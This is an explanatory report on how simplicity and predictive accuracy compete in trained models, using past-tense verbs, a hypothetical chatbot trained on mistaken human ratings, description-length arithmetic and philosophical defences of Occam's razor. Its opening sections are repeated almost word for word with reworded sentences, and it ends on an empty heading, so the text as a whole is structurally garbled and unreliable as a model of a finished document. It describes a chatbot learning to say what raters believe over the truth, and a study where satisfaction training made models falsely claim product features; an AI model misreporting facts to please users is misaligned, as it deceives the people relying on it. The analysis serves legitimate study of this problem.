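# Simplicity and predictive accuracy as competing pressures on which concepts a trained model keeps

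## What does it mean for a trained model to keep a simple concept?

Machine learning fits a program to examples instead of having people write its rules by hand. Two pressures shape what the program ends up computing. Learning methods tend to arrive at simple rules, and training rewards accurate prediction of the examples, including those where a simple rule gives the wrong answer. These pressures usually favour the same rule, since a simple rule that is right in most cases also predicts well. They conflict when the examples contain exceptions, because the program can then predict more accurately by becoming more complicated or switching to a different rule. For example, companies train chatbots partly on people's judgements of their answers, and people make mistakes, so "tell the truth" may not be the rule that best predicts those judgements.

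Nearly all the experiments in this field use neural networks. A neural network is a formula with a large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. The weights determine what the network outputs for a given input, such as the sounds of an English verb. Training usually starts from random weights and compares the network's outputs with the answers attached to the examples (the labels). The training loss is a single number that measures how badly the outputs match the labels. Gradient descent calculates which small change to each weight would lower the loss, adjusts all the weights accordingly, and repeats this many thousands of times. This procedure uses only the loss to adjust the weights and doesn't check which rule they implement.

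Developers often add a term that penalizes complexity. Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, write the whole quantity that training minimizes as

$$\mathcal{L}(w)=\sum_{\mu=1}^{n}\ell\big(y^{\mu},f_{w}(x^{\mu})\big)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\,r(w)$$

Here $x^{\mu}$ is the input of example $\mu$, $y^{\mu}$ is its label, $f_w$ is the network with weights $w$, and $\ell$ measures the mismatch between the network's output and the label on that example. The sum over all $n$ examples is the training loss. The second term is regularization. In the simplest version, $r(w)$ is the sum of the squared weights, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly large weights are penalized. Weight decay, a common setting in network training, has a similar effect because it shrinks the weights a little at every step. Neither term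 directly measures generalization, which is success on cases outside the training examples.

Here, a concept is a property or rule that a model computes from its input and uses to produce its output, whether or not the model has a word for it.

### Verbs and raters

Most English verbs form the past tense by adding "-ed", but some have irregular forms such as "went", "sang" and "threw". The rule "add -ed" is the shorter hypothesis, right in most training cases and wrong in the rest. Kirov and Cotterell (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, took 4,039 verbs from a dictionary database, 168 of them irregular, and trained a network on four fifths of them. They also tested an older rule-learning program, which never preferred an irregular form in their tests, even for irregular verbs in its training data, but still scored 96.0 percent on the training verbs. The network scored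 99.8 percent on the training verbs and got 97.6 percent of the irregular ones right. On verbs outside its training data, it got 98.9 percent of the regulars and 28.6 percent of the irregulars right, and all its mistakes on irregulars came from adding "-ed", as in "throwed". *Are we there yet?* (2019) addressed the separate dispute over whether such networks resemble human learners, and found too little evidence to call them good models of how people inflect words.

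This report calls "went" a listed exception because no pattern leads from "go" to "went", so a learner has to store it. Treating all irregular verbs this way is a simplification, because some of them share a pattern. *Internal and External Dynamics in Language* (Cuskley, Pugliese and colleagues, 2014) sorts irregular verbs into 52 classes by how the past tense changes the stem. Some classes contain only one verb, but others contain several, such as "sing" and "ring". Kirov and Cotterell's network produced "slung" for "sling", a verb it had not been trained on, presumably by analogy with "fling" and "cling". A dataset in which every exception has to be stored must be built artificially, and Farné and colleagues built one by giving random labels to a fraction of their training examples.

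The other running example comes from *What Values May an AI Learn?*, an essay in an online introduction to AI alignment, though the numbers here are invented. A developer trains a chatbot on 10,000 answers that people have rated. Raters approve of an answer when it matches what they believe. On 9,700 of the questions, the rater's belief is correct. On the other 300, the rater is mistaken, so they reject the true answer and would have approved the false one. The plain rule, "say what is true", predicts 9,700 of the ratings.

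As a share of the data, 300 in 10,000 is close to 168 in 4,039. But the 300 have a common source. A model that can work out what the rater believes can predict every one of them with a single short rule, "say what the rater believes", and the same rule also covers the 9,700 ordinary cases. These are patterned exceptions, and the short rule that captures them is a rival rule. Had the 300 bad ratings come from people clicking the wrong button at random, there would be nothing to find and they would be listed exceptions like "went". So the number of exceptions alone doesn't fix what a learner can do about them. (The essay's author argues that the rival rule is about as simple as honesty for a model already trained to predict users' replies. That claim is contested and a later section takes it up.)

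### How training can end

With exceptions in the data, training can leave the plain rule standing alone, leave it standing with the exceptions memorized beside it, or replace it with the rival rule. For the chatbot:

| Outcome | Ratings predicted in training | Answer to a new question when the rater is right | Answer to a new question when the rater is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rule alone | 9,700 of 10,000 | true | true |
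| Plain rule plus memorized exceptions | 10,000 of 10,000 | true | true |
| Replacement by the rival rule | 10,000 of 10,000 | true | what the rater believes |

A developer who looks only at how well the model predicts its training data cannot tell memorized exceptions from replacement, because both score perfectly. The plain rule alone trails by three percentage points, which could just as well mean that training stopped early. Yet on new questions the model with memorized exceptions behaves like the plain rule. (This assumes that stored exceptions stay where they are. "Slung" is a reminder that they can spread to similar cases.)

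New test questions don't automatically help. Suppose the developer tries 1,000 of them and the raters are wrong about 30, the same rate as before. If the raters mark the answers, the plain rule scores 970, with or without its memorized exceptions, and the rival rule scores 1,000. The scores swap if the answers are marked against the truth. Accuracy on new cases is a different quantity from accuracy on the training data, and it also depends on which answers are counted as correct.

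Models that perform equally well in training can behave differently on other inputs. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) describes 270 small transformers (the network design behind today's language models) trained to accept or reject strings of parentheses. In the training data, every string to be accepted had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and nested them properly, and every string to be rejected failed on both counts. A model could therefore get everything right either by counting or by checking the nesting. All 270 reached at least 99 percent accuracy on familiar kinds of string. The researchers then tested them on 1,000 strings with equal counts but bad nesting, such as "))((". The models fell into distinct clusters, with some accepting nearly all of these strings and others rejecting most of them. A near-perfect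 score is thus little evidence of which rule a model follows. The experiment doesn't test whether the pressure for accuracy can make a model abandon a simple rule, because the training data contained no exceptions to either rule.

Farné and colleagues deal with the problem by measuring two errors separately. Generalization error is the share of new inputs on which the trained model departs from the underlying rule. Memorization error is the share of randomly labelled training examples whose labels the model fails to reproduce. (About half of the random labels match the rule by chance, so it takes 6 percent random labels to get 3 percent real exceptions.) A model that keeps the simple rule and stores the exceptions has low error on both measures. They also point out that the learner can't distinguish their "facts" from label noise, since nothing in the training data marks which labels came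 from the rule. Whether storing them is a success depends on what people want from the model, and they generally want it to keep "went" but not the raters' 300 mistakes.

How often an exception recurs also matters. Cuskley and colleagues found that 65 to 70 percent of past-tense uses in American texts from 1830 to 1989 were irregular, because the most common verbs are irregular. A speaker who only knew "add -ed" would therefore be right about some 96 percent of the verbs in Kirov and Cotterell's list but wrong in roughly two thirds of actual uses, whereas memorizing "went" helps in nearly every conversation. The effect on a trained model depends on how often each verb appears in the training data. Kirov and Cotterell gave every verb equal weight, but if they had repeated each verb as often as people use it, the irregulars would have made up most of the training loss. For the chatbot, memorizing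 one rater's error helps only if the same question comes up again.

### Three senses of "keep"

Saying that a model kept a simple concept may mean that the concept still governs the model's behavior. Researchers can test this on cases where the simple rule and its rival give different answers, as Li and colleagues did with the badly nested strings. For the chatbot, these cases are the questions the rater gets wrong, and finding them takes someone who knows better than the rater.

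Keeping a concept may also mean that the model still represents it internally, whether or not it shows in the output. The usual tool for checking this is a probe, a small classifier trained to read a concept from a model's internal activations (the numbers that the network computes on the way from input to output). In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned existing language models (trained them further on a smaller, more specific dataset) to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic mistakes when the name was "Bob". In the addition task, for instance, Bob counts a sum as correct if its first digit is one too high. The researchers trained probes only on Alice's prompts and then applied them to Bob's. The probes could still pick out the right answer when the model gave the wrong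 one. On a standard measure of how well a classifier ranks true statements above false ones, the best kind of probe recovered 89 percent of the gap between truthful and untruthful contexts.

I would not generalize from that figure, because the fine-tuning still rewarded correct answers under Alice's name, which kept the truth useful to the models.

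## What does it mean for a trained model to keep a simple concept?

Machine learning fits a program to examples, so nobody has to write its rules by hand. Two pressures shape what the program ends up computing. Learning methods tend to arrive at simple rules, and training rewards accurate prediction of the examples, including those where a simple rule gives the wrong answer. These pressures mostly agree, since a simple rule that is right in most cases also predicts well. They conflict when the examples contain exceptions, because the program can then score better by growing more complicated or by switching to a different rule. For example, companies train chatbots partly on people's judgements of their answers, and people make mistakes, so "tell the truth" may not be the rule that best predicts the judgements.

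Most experiments on this question use neural networks. A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which determine its output for a given input, such as the sounds of an English verb. Training usually starts from random weights and compares the network's outputs with the answers attached to the examples (the labels). The training loss is a single number that measures how far the outputs are from the labels. Gradient descent calculates which small change to each weight would lower the loss, adjusts all the weights accordingly, and repeats this many thousands of times. It uses only the loss to adjust the weights and doesn't check which rule they implement.

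Developers often add a term that penalizes complexity. Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, write the whole quantity that training minimizes as

$$\mathcal{L}(w)=\sum_{\mu=1}^{n}\ell\big(y^{\mu},f_{w}(x^{\mu})\big)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\,r(w)$$

Here $x^{\mu}$ is the input of example $\mu$, $y^{\mu}$ is its label, $f_w$ is the network with weights $w$, and $\ell$ measures the mismatch on each example. The sum over all $n$ examples is the training loss. The second term is regularization. In the simplest version, $r(w)$ is the sum of the squared weights, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the term penalizes large weights. Weight decay, a common setting in network training, has a similar effect because it shrinks the weights slightly at every step. Neither term directly measures generalization, which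 is success on cases outside the training examples.

Here, a concept is a property or rule that a model computes from its input and uses to produce its output, whether or not the model has a word for it.

### Verbs and raters

Most English verbs form the past tense by adding "-ed", but some are irregular, such as "went", "sang" and "threw". The rule "add -ed" is the shorter hypothesis, right in most training cases and wrong in the rest. In *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, Kirov and Cotterell (2018) took 4,039 verbs from a dictionary database, 168 of them irregular, and trained a network on four fifths of them. For comparison, they ran an older rule-learning program, which in their tests never rated an irregular form above the regular one, even for irregular verbs in its training data. It still scored 96.0 percent on the training verbs. The network scored 99.8 percent on the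 same verbs and got 97.6 percent of the irregular ones right. On verbs outside its training data, it got 98.9 percent of the regulars and 28.6 percent of the irregulars right, and all its mistakes on irregulars came from adding "-ed", as in "throwed". Whether such networks resemble human learners is a separate dispute, and *Are we there yet?* (2019) found too little evidence to call them good models of how people inflect words.

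"Went" is a listed exception that a learner has to store, because no pattern leads to it from "go". Treating all irregular verbs this way is a simplification. Cuskley, Pugliese and colleagues (2014), in *Internal and External Dynamics in Language*, sorted irregular verbs into 52 classes by how the past tense changes the stem. Some verbs are alone in their class, but others share one, like "sing" and "ring". Kirov and Cotterell's network learned some of these shared patterns. It produced "slung" for "sling", a verb outside its training data, apparently by analogy with "fling" and "cling". To get exceptions that follow no pattern at all, one has to build the data artificially, as Farné and colleagues did by giving a fraction of their training examples random labels.

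The other running example adapts a thought experiment from *What Values May an AI Learn?*, an essay in an online introduction to AI alignment. Say a developer trains a chatbot on 10,000 rated answers, and raters approve of an answer when it matches what they believe. The rater's belief is correct on 9,700 of the questions. On the other 300, the rater is mistaken, so they approve of a false answer and mark down a true one. The plain rule, "say what is true", predicts 9,700 of the ratings.

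As a share of the data, 300 in 10,000 is close to 168 in 4,039. But the 300 have a common source. A model that can work out what the rater believes can predict every one of them with a single short rule, "say what the rater believes", and the same rule also covers the 9,700 ordinary cases. These are patterned exceptions, and the short rule that captures them is a rival rule. Had the 300 bad ratings come from people clicking the wrong button at random, there would be nothing to find and they would be listed exceptions like "went". So the number of exceptions alone doesn't fix what a learner can do about them. (The essay's author argues that the rival rule is about as simple as honesty for a model that already predicts users' replies, which is a contested claim.)

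### How training can end

With exceptions in the data, training can leave the plain rule standing alone, leave it standing with the exceptions memorized beside it, or replace it with the rival rule. For the chatbot:

| Outcome | Ratings predicted in training | Answer to a new question when the rater is right | Answer to a new question when the rater is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rule alone | 9,700 of 10,000 | true | true |
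| Plain rule plus memorized exceptions | 10,000 of 10,000 | true | true |
| Replacement by the rival rule | 10,000 of 10,000 | true | what the rater believes |

A developer who looks only at how well the model predicts its training data cannot tell memorized exceptions from replacement, because both score perfectly. The plain rule alone trails by three percentage points, which could just as well mean that training stopped early. Yet on new questions the model with memorized exceptions behaves like the plain rule. (This assumes that stored exceptions stay where they are. "Slung" is a reminder that they can spread to similar cases.)

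New test questions don't automatically help, because the scores depend on who marks the answers. Suppose the developer tries 1,000 new questions and the raters are wrong about 30 of them, the same rate as before. If the raters mark the test, the plain rule scores 970, with or without its memorized exceptions, and the rival rule scores 1,000. If someone who knows the truth marks it, the plain rule scores 1,000 and the rival scores 970. Accuracy on new cases is also a different quantity from accuracy on the training data.

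It is easy to produce models that behave the same in training but differently elsewhere. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of parentheses. In the training data, every string to be accepted had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and was properly nested, while every string to be rejected had neither property. A model could therefore get everything right by checking either the counts or the nesting. All 270 reached at least 99 percent accuracy on familiar kinds of string. The researchers then tested them on 1,000 strings with equal counts but bad nesting, such as "))((". The models fell into distinct clusters, with some accepting nearly all of these strings and others rejecting most of them. The training data contained no exceptions to either rule, so the experiment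 doesn't test whether pressure for accuracy makes a model drop a simple rule. It does show that we can learn little about which rule a model follows from a near-perfect score.

Farné and colleagues address this problem by measuring two errors separately. Their generalization error is the share of new inputs on which the trained model departs from the underlying rule. Their memorization error is the share of randomly labelled training examples whose labels the model fails to reproduce. (About half of the random labels match the rule by chance, so it takes 6 percent random labels to get 3 percent real exceptions.) A model that keeps the simple rule and stores the exceptions has low error on both measures. Nothing in the training data distinguishes these stored "facts" from label noise. Whether storing them is a success depends on what people want from the model afterwards, since everyone wants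 it to keep "went" but nobody, on reflection, wants it to keep the raters' 300 mistakes.

How often an exception recurs also matters. Cuskley and colleagues found that 65 to 70 percent of all past-tense uses in American texts from 1830 to 1989 were irregular, because the most common verbs tend to be irregular. So a speaker who only knew "add -ed" would be right about roughly 96 percent of the verbs in Kirov and Cotterell's list but wrong in about two thirds of actual uses. Memorizing "went" is worthwhile because it keeps appearing in new sentences. Kirov and Cotterell gave each verb equal weight. If they had repeated each verb as often as people use it, mistakes on irregular verbs would have counted far more in training. Memorizing one rater's error helps the chatbot only if the same question comes up again.

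### Three senses of "keep"

Saying that a model kept a simple concept may mean that the concept still determines what the model does. One can test this on cases where the simple rule and the competing rule give different answers, as Li and colleagues did with the badly nested strings. For the chatbot, these cases are the questions the rater gets wrong, and finding them requires someone who can recognize the rater's mistakes.

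They may instead mean that the model still represents the concept internally, whatever it outputs. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that learns to detect a concept from a model's internal activations (the numbers the model computes between input and output). Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned existing language models, or trained them further on a smaller and more specific dataset, to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic mistakes when the name was "Bob". In the addition task, for instance, Bob counts a sum as correct if its first digit is one too high. Probes trained only on Alice's prompts still mostly gave the correct answer on Bob's. The best kind of probe recovered 89 percent of the gap between truthful and untruthful contexts on a standard measure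 of how well a classifier ranks true statements above false ones.

That figure may be higher than is typical, because the fine-tuning kept rewarding correct answers under Alice's name, so information about the truth remained useful for the task. But there is a similar result without the artificial set-up. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) describes using a probe to choose among 30 answers a model had generated to the same question, and concludes that a model can encode which answer is correct and still produce an incorrect one.

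Training on human approval can open the same gap. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used language models as shopping assistants and told them whether a product had the feature that the customer wanted. When the feature was absent, one model claimed it was present 11.8 percent of the time before training for user satisfaction and 67.9 percent of the time afterwards. The researchers also used multiple-choice questions to estimate what the models "believed", and found that the models' claims matched these estimates less closely after training. They conclude that training had made the models less committed to reporting the truth more than it had confused them about it. Multiple-choice answers are weaker evidence about representation than probe results, because the answers are themselves outputs.

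The remaining sense is historical, meaning that the model learned the concept early in training and later lost it. The clearest cases involve transformers that see a few worked examples of a task in their input and must continue the pattern. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) discusses models that first approximate a generalizing solution, which works well for any task of that kind, and then move to a memorizing solution, which is specialized for the tasks in their training data. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) reports the same sequence when the number of training tasks is neither very small nor very large, and the training loss keeps falling as the general ability fades. According to *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026), the generalizing solution is roughly a coarse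 version of the memorizing one, so a model passes through it first.

The loss of a concept can also be partial. Wang, Finn and Liu (2026), in *The two clocks and the innovation window*, trained image generators on small black-and-white grids that obey a hidden rule about even numbers. For easy rules, the generators first produced new grids that obeyed the rule, and much later began to reproduce grids from the training set. In the run they describe most closely, adherence to the rule dipped only slightly at that point, but the share of valid grids that were new declined. Loss can also be temporary. On the usual account, children learning English first say "came", then say "comed" for a while, and then return to "came".

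A concept that no longer affects a model's output on familiar inputs may still affect it on unfamiliar ones. A small cluster of Li and colleagues' models classified the badly nested strings by the first symbol alone, accepting any that began with an opening parenthesis. They can't have used this shortcut on familiar strings, where it gets half of the negative examples wrong. Other models behaved the same way for part of their training and then stopped. Li and colleagues hypothesise that the shortcut is left over from early training and that the models learned to suppress it only on the familiar strings. The only models that still followed it after training had one layer and no weight decay. Every one-layer model with weight decay used the parenthesis count instead.

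## How much accuracy can a simpler hypothesis give up and still be preferred?

To weigh accuracy against simplicity, one has to measure both in the same unit. The minimum description length principle, which the information theorist Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, uses bits. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. The best hypothesis $H$ for some data $D$ is then the one with the smallest total

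$$L(H)+L(D\mid H)$$

where $L(H)$ is the number of bits it takes to state the hypothesis, and $L(D\mid H)$ is the number it takes to state the data to someone who already knows the hypothesis. An elaborate rule makes the first term large, and a rule that is often wrong makes the second term large. Because the message has these two parts, people call it a two-part code.

Quinlan and Rivest (1989), in *Inferring Decision Trees Using the Minimum Description Length Principle*, applied the idea to decision trees, which classify a case by asking a series of questions about it. They imagine two people with the same table of cases, except that the receiver's copy lacks the column of labels. The sender describes a tree and then points out the cases that the tree gets wrong. When there are only two possible labels, pointing out a case is enough to correct it. With $n$ cases and $k$ exceptions, this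 costs

$$\log_2(b+1)+\log_2\binom{n}{k}$$

bits. The first term is the cost of stating how many exceptions there are, where $b$ is the largest number there could be. The second is the cost of stating which $k$ of the $n$ cases they are.

Their toy example has 14 Saturday mornings, nine of them suitable for some unspecified activity and five unsuitable. Their coding scheme gives these costs:

| Tree | Bits for the tree | Bits for the exceptions | Total | Training mistakes |
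|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Suitable" every time | 2.0 | 14.0 | 16.0 | 5 of 14 |
| One question, about humidity | 7.0 | 11.9 | 18.9 | 4 of 14 |
| Three questions | 18.2 | 5.6 | 23.8 | 0 of 14 |

(The last tree still needs 5.6 bits for exceptions because the sender has to say that each of its five groups has none.) Quinlan and Rivest conclude that one should guess "suitable" for every new morning. The principle favours a hypothesis that is wrong about more than a third of its training cases over one that is never wrong, because with only 14 cases a tree saves fewer bits on exceptions than it takes to describe.

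### The chatbot's ratings in bits

The same arithmetic works for the chatbot with 10,000 rated answers, where "say what is true" has 300 exceptions. Stating which 300 costs

$$\log_2\binom{10000}{300}\approx 1{,}940\ \text{bits}$$

or about 6.5 bits per exception. The rival rule, "say what the rater believes", has no exceptions and avoids this cost. (Under either rule the sender also spends about 12 bits on the number of exceptions, even if that number is zero, so this part cancels.) The rival therefore has the smaller total if stating it takes less than about 1,940 bits more than stating the plain rule. For a sense of scale, 1,940 bits is about 240 characters of ordinary computer text.

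With 1,000 ratings and 30 exceptions, the error rate is the same but the saving is only about 190 bits. If the rival is 500 bits longer than the plain rule, the plain rule gives the shorter total description at 1,000 ratings and the rival does at 10,000. The totals are equal near 2,600 ratings. The preference changes because the number of bits needed to state a rule is fixed, while the number needed to list its exceptions grows as ratings are added.

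One can also turn the calculation around and ask how many exceptions the plain rule can have before a perfect rival, 500 bits longer, overtakes it:

| Training cases | Most exceptions the plain rule can have | As a share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 111 | 11 percent |
| 10,000 | 56 | 0.56 percent |
| 100,000 | 39 | 0.04 percent |

So there is no fixed percentage of accuracy that simplicity is worth. A 500-bit advantage buys a few dozen exceptions in a large dataset and about a hundred in a small one. (The number falls by almost two thirds between the first row and the last because it takes more bits to point to one case among 100,000 than to one among 1,000.)

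If the rival predicted only 200 of the 300 bad ratings and made no new mistakes, encoding the remaining 100 exceptions would take about 800 bits, so the rival could be up to 1,135 bits longer than the plain rule and still be preferred.

All of this depends on the exceptions having a pattern. If the 300 bad ratings had instead come from people clicking the wrong button at random, one could treat them as noise by adding to the plain rule the claim that each rating has a 3 percent chance of being wrong. An efficient code uses $-\log_2 p$ bits for an event with probability $p$, so each ordinary rating takes 0.044 bits and each wrong one takes 5.06, or 1,944 bits altogether. One could also store the 300 exceptions in the model as part of the hypothesis. The list still takes 1,940 bits, but those bits now count toward $L(H)$ instead of $L(D\mid H)$. The totals are within a few bits of each other,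 so description length gives almost no reason to choose between a model that treats the exceptions as noise and one that has memorized them all.

The tie breaks when the same exception recurs, because storing it once then takes fewer bits than marking every occurrence. If 50 of 10,000 past-tense verbs in a text are "went", marking each of them as an exception to "add -ed" takes about 450 bits, not counting any spelling. Storing "go" as a special case takes about 12 bits to pick it out of a list of some 4,000 verbs, plus the bits to spell "went" once.

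### Description length as Bayes' rule

By Bayes' rule, the probability of a hypothesis after seeing the data is proportional to its prior probability (how plausible it was beforehand) times its likelihood (how probable it makes the data). If a hypothesis of length $L(H)$ has prior probability proportional to $2^{-L(H)}$, and it gives the data probability $2^{-L(D\mid H)}$, then

$$P(H\mid D)\;\propto\;2^{-L(H)}\times 2^{-L(D\mid H)}=2^{-[L(H)+L(D\mid H)]}$$

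and the hypothesis with the shortest total is also the most probable one. Quinlan and Rivest see the practical benefit as convenience, since it is easier to think about how to encode a tree than about how probable it is.

In these terms, a rival rule that is 500 bits longer starts with odds of $2^{500}$ to 1 against it, and 10,000 ratings multiply its odds by about $2^{1940}$. Near the break-even point, each further hundred ratings with the usual three mistakes multiply the odds by about 700,000. A learner that followed Bayes' rule exactly would thus be nearly certain of the plain rule at 2,500 ratings and nearly certain of the rival at 2,700. (The free energy formula, which concerns the solutions that neural networks favour as data accumulate, makes a similar trade between fit and complexity.)

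The priors needn't have exactly this form. One can count each bit of data $c$ times and minimize $L(H)+c\,L(D\mid H)$, which gives exceptions more weight relative to complexity. Raising $c$ works like lowering $\lambda$, the strength of the complexity penalty in Farné and colleagues' training objective. With $c=2$, the rival could be about 3,880 bits longer than the plain rule and still be preferred.

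Quinlan and Rivest tried several values of $c$ on six datasets, building trees from two thirds of the data and testing them on the rest. On the Endgame dataset, the standard setting of $c=1$ gave a tree with 15 leaves that misclassified 17.9 percent of new cases. With $c=2$ the tree had 35 leaves and the error fell to 11.5 percent. On the Prob-Disj dataset, the tree grew from 17 leaves to 45 and the error fell from 20.5 to 13.5 percent. Raising $c$ to 8 doubled the size of the Endgame tree again without reducing its error, and on a third dataset extra leaves made no difference. Quinlan and Rivest had little theory to justify any value other than 1, but they suspected that their way of encoding trees was wasteful, which would make large trees look worse than they should. Whether or not that was the cause, the standard setting gave simplicity too much weight on some of these datasets, and they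 could only tell by testing on new cases.

### What could justify the preference?

The calculations so far assume that a shorter hypothesis deserves a higher prior. This is a version of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simpler explanations. Philosophers disagree about what justifies it, partly because "simpler" has several meanings. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity in the Philosophy of Science*, a simpler theory may posit fewer entities or causes, have fewer adjustable parameters, or rely on fewer extra assumptions.

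Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, from the 1960s, builds the preference into the prior. It considers every computable theory that fits the observations so far and predicts the next one by a weighted vote in which shorter theories count for more, as Wikipedia's *Occam's razor* (2014) summarizes it. The weight of a theory that takes $L$ bits to write as a program is $2^{-L}$. (Nobody can run this procedure exactly, because no program can determine in general what all other programs will output.)

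If the labels follow some rule that takes 500 bits to state, the vote will favour the wrong label at most 500 times, however many labels it predicts. The rule starts with weight $2^{-500}$ and never makes a mistake, so the vote as a whole must give the true sequence of labels a probability of at least $2^{-500}$, whatever its length. Each time the vote favours the wrong label, it has given the right one a probability of at most one half, which cuts the probability of the true sequence by at least half. This can happen at most 500 times before that probability falls below $2^{-500}$.

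But the proof works for any weights that add up to no more than one. If someone had given the same 500-bit rule a weight of $2^{-20}$ on a hunch, the limit would be 20 mistakes. The limit is lower when the right rule starts with a higher weight, but this doesn't show that the right rule is likely to be short. A weaker argument for shortness is that infinitely many hypotheses can't all have a substantial share of the probability. Since there are vastly more long hypotheses than short ones, most long ones must get very little. Any particular long hypothesis could still start with more weight than any particular short one.

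Forster and Sober (1994), in *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories*, drew on a result by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike about fitting curves to noisy data. A family of curves with more adjustable parameters can fit more of the noise in a sample, so its fit to that sample overstates how well it will predict new data. Akaike worked out the average size of this overstatement for large samples. The correction is to subtract one from the natural logarithm of the best-fitting curve's likelihood for each adjustable parameter, or about 1.4 bits per parameter. Simplicity then matters because it corrects an estimate of predictive accuracy, which doesn't require assuming that nature is simple. According to Norton (2021), in *Simplicity in Model Selection*, this was a revelation to philosophers, who had thought that judging simplicity took insight and couldn't be done with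 a formula.

Akaike's correction doesn't support the 500-bit handicap in the chatbot example, though. It penalizes flexibility, meaning the range of different datasets that a family of hypotheses could have fitted. "Say what is true" and "say what the rater believes" are both rules with nothing to adjust, so neither gets a larger penalty for being longer to state, and the one that fits better is preferred almost at once.

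### Counting hypotheses

Statistical learning theory, the standard mathematical framework for analysing machine learning, also has an argument that seems to favour short hypotheses. The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg traces an influential version to a 1987 paper by Blumer and colleagues (Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, gives the history and a critique). A simplified form goes like this. Take a rule that is wrong about a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all cases. The probability that it nevertheless gets $m$ independent training cases right is $(1-\varepsilon)^m$. At most $2^{500}$ rules can be written in exactly 500 bits, so the probability that any rule this bad or worse gets through is at most

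$$2^{500}(1-\varepsilon)^m$$

With 10,000 training cases, this is below 5 percent for $\varepsilon=0.035$, so training is unlikely to turn up a 500-bit rule that fits all 10,000 ratings but is wrong about more than 3.5 percent of new ones. With 1,000 training cases, the same calculation only rules out error rates of 30 percent or more.

Here too, shortness matters less than it seems to, because the calculation uses only the number of rules under consideration. Judea Pearl pointed out in 1978, in a passage that Sterkenburg quotes, that an arbitrary set with the same number of hypotheses would have given identical results. Daniel Herrmann later illustrated the point by deriving a parallel guarantee for an "Anti-Occam algorithm", which chooses from small sets of complicated hypotheses.

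The guarantee also covers only new cases labeled by the same source as the training data. For the chatbot, those labels are the raters' ratings, including the mistaken ones. So with 10,000 ratings, the argument gives no reason to keep "say what is true" once a compact rival predicts the ratings better.

### Domingos's objection

In the late 1990s, the computer scientist Pedro Domingos distinguished two versions of Occam's razor. He accepted the first, which recommends simple hypotheses because simplicity is desirable in itself, for instance because people can understand them. The second says that the simpler of two hypotheses with the same training error is likely to make fewer errors on new cases. Domingos argued that this is false as a general claim, because for every domain where the simpler hypothesis does better, there is another where the more complicated one does.

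He relied on no-free-lunch theorems. For example, if ten cases remain unlabelled and all 1,024 ways to label them are equally likely whatever the training data look like, any rule, simple or not, will get five of the ten right on average. Hardly anyone believes that the world is like this, but someone who says that simple rules do better has to say which labellings are more likely, and that is a claim about the domain. Domingos made a similar complaint about the counting argument. If we pick a small set of hypotheses before looking at the data and one of them fits, we have reason to trust it. But the theory provides no way to choose the set, so finding a hypothesis that fits is a matter of luck.

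Sterkenburg accepts both points and defends a more modest version, in which simplicity is a property of a whole class of hypotheses, measured by its VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis). This is the size of the largest set of cases that hypotheses in the class can label in every possible way. A class with a high VC dimension can fit almost anything, so a good fit is only weak evidence for the hypothesis. The number of parameters can be a poor guide to VC dimension. The sine curves $\sin(\alpha x)$ have only one adjustable parameter, but their VC dimension is infinite, because with a suitable $\alpha$ the curve can separate the two labels in samples of any size.

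A theorem then connects simplicity with reliability. Training error is a dependable guide to the error on new cases, for every hypothesis in the class at once and whatever the source of the data, if and only if the VC dimension is finite. The gap between the two errors is at most roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{d-\log\delta}{m}}$$

up to a constant factor, where $d$ is the VC dimension, $m$ the number of training cases and $\delta$ the accepted risk that the guarantee fails. Someone who wants this guarantee therefore has a reason to choose a simple class, even without believing that the truth is simple. The guarantee only says that the learner will find nearly the best hypothesis in the class, and the best one may still be bad. Taken to its limit, the advice would be to pick a class with a single hypothesis and learn nothing. What one already knows about the domain has to pull the other way.

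Sterkenburg's (2026) sequel, *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor: Regularization*, which is still a preliminary version, extends the argument to methods that trade fit for simplicity during learning. The learner arranges classes in order of increasing complexity and minimizes the training error plus a penalty that grows with the complexity of the class. Sterkenburg argues that this is a good bet for someone who doesn't know how complex the truth is. In an example with 100 nested classes, whose VC dimensions run from 1 to 100, the penalty roughly halves the error bound if the best hypothesis is already in class 25, and worsens it by only two or three percent if the best hypothesis first appears in class 100. If the learner ends up choosing a hypothesis from one of the last classes, that is a sign that the ordering was a poor match for the problem and that it may be time to start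 again with another.

This seems to me the strongest of these defences, because it doesn't need the claim that Domingos attacks. It has gaps, which Sterkenburg acknowledges. He can't prove that every method with such guarantees has to trade fit for simplicity, and cross-validation (choosing between hypotheses by testing them on held-back data) may be an exception. He makes no claim about some techniques used with neural networks, and he leaves for later the problem that very large networks often generalize well without any explicit penalty on complexity. Because the argument is about classes of hypotheses chosen before seeing the data, it also can't show that "say what is true" is a better bet than "say what the rater believes" merely because it is shorter.

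### Short in which language?

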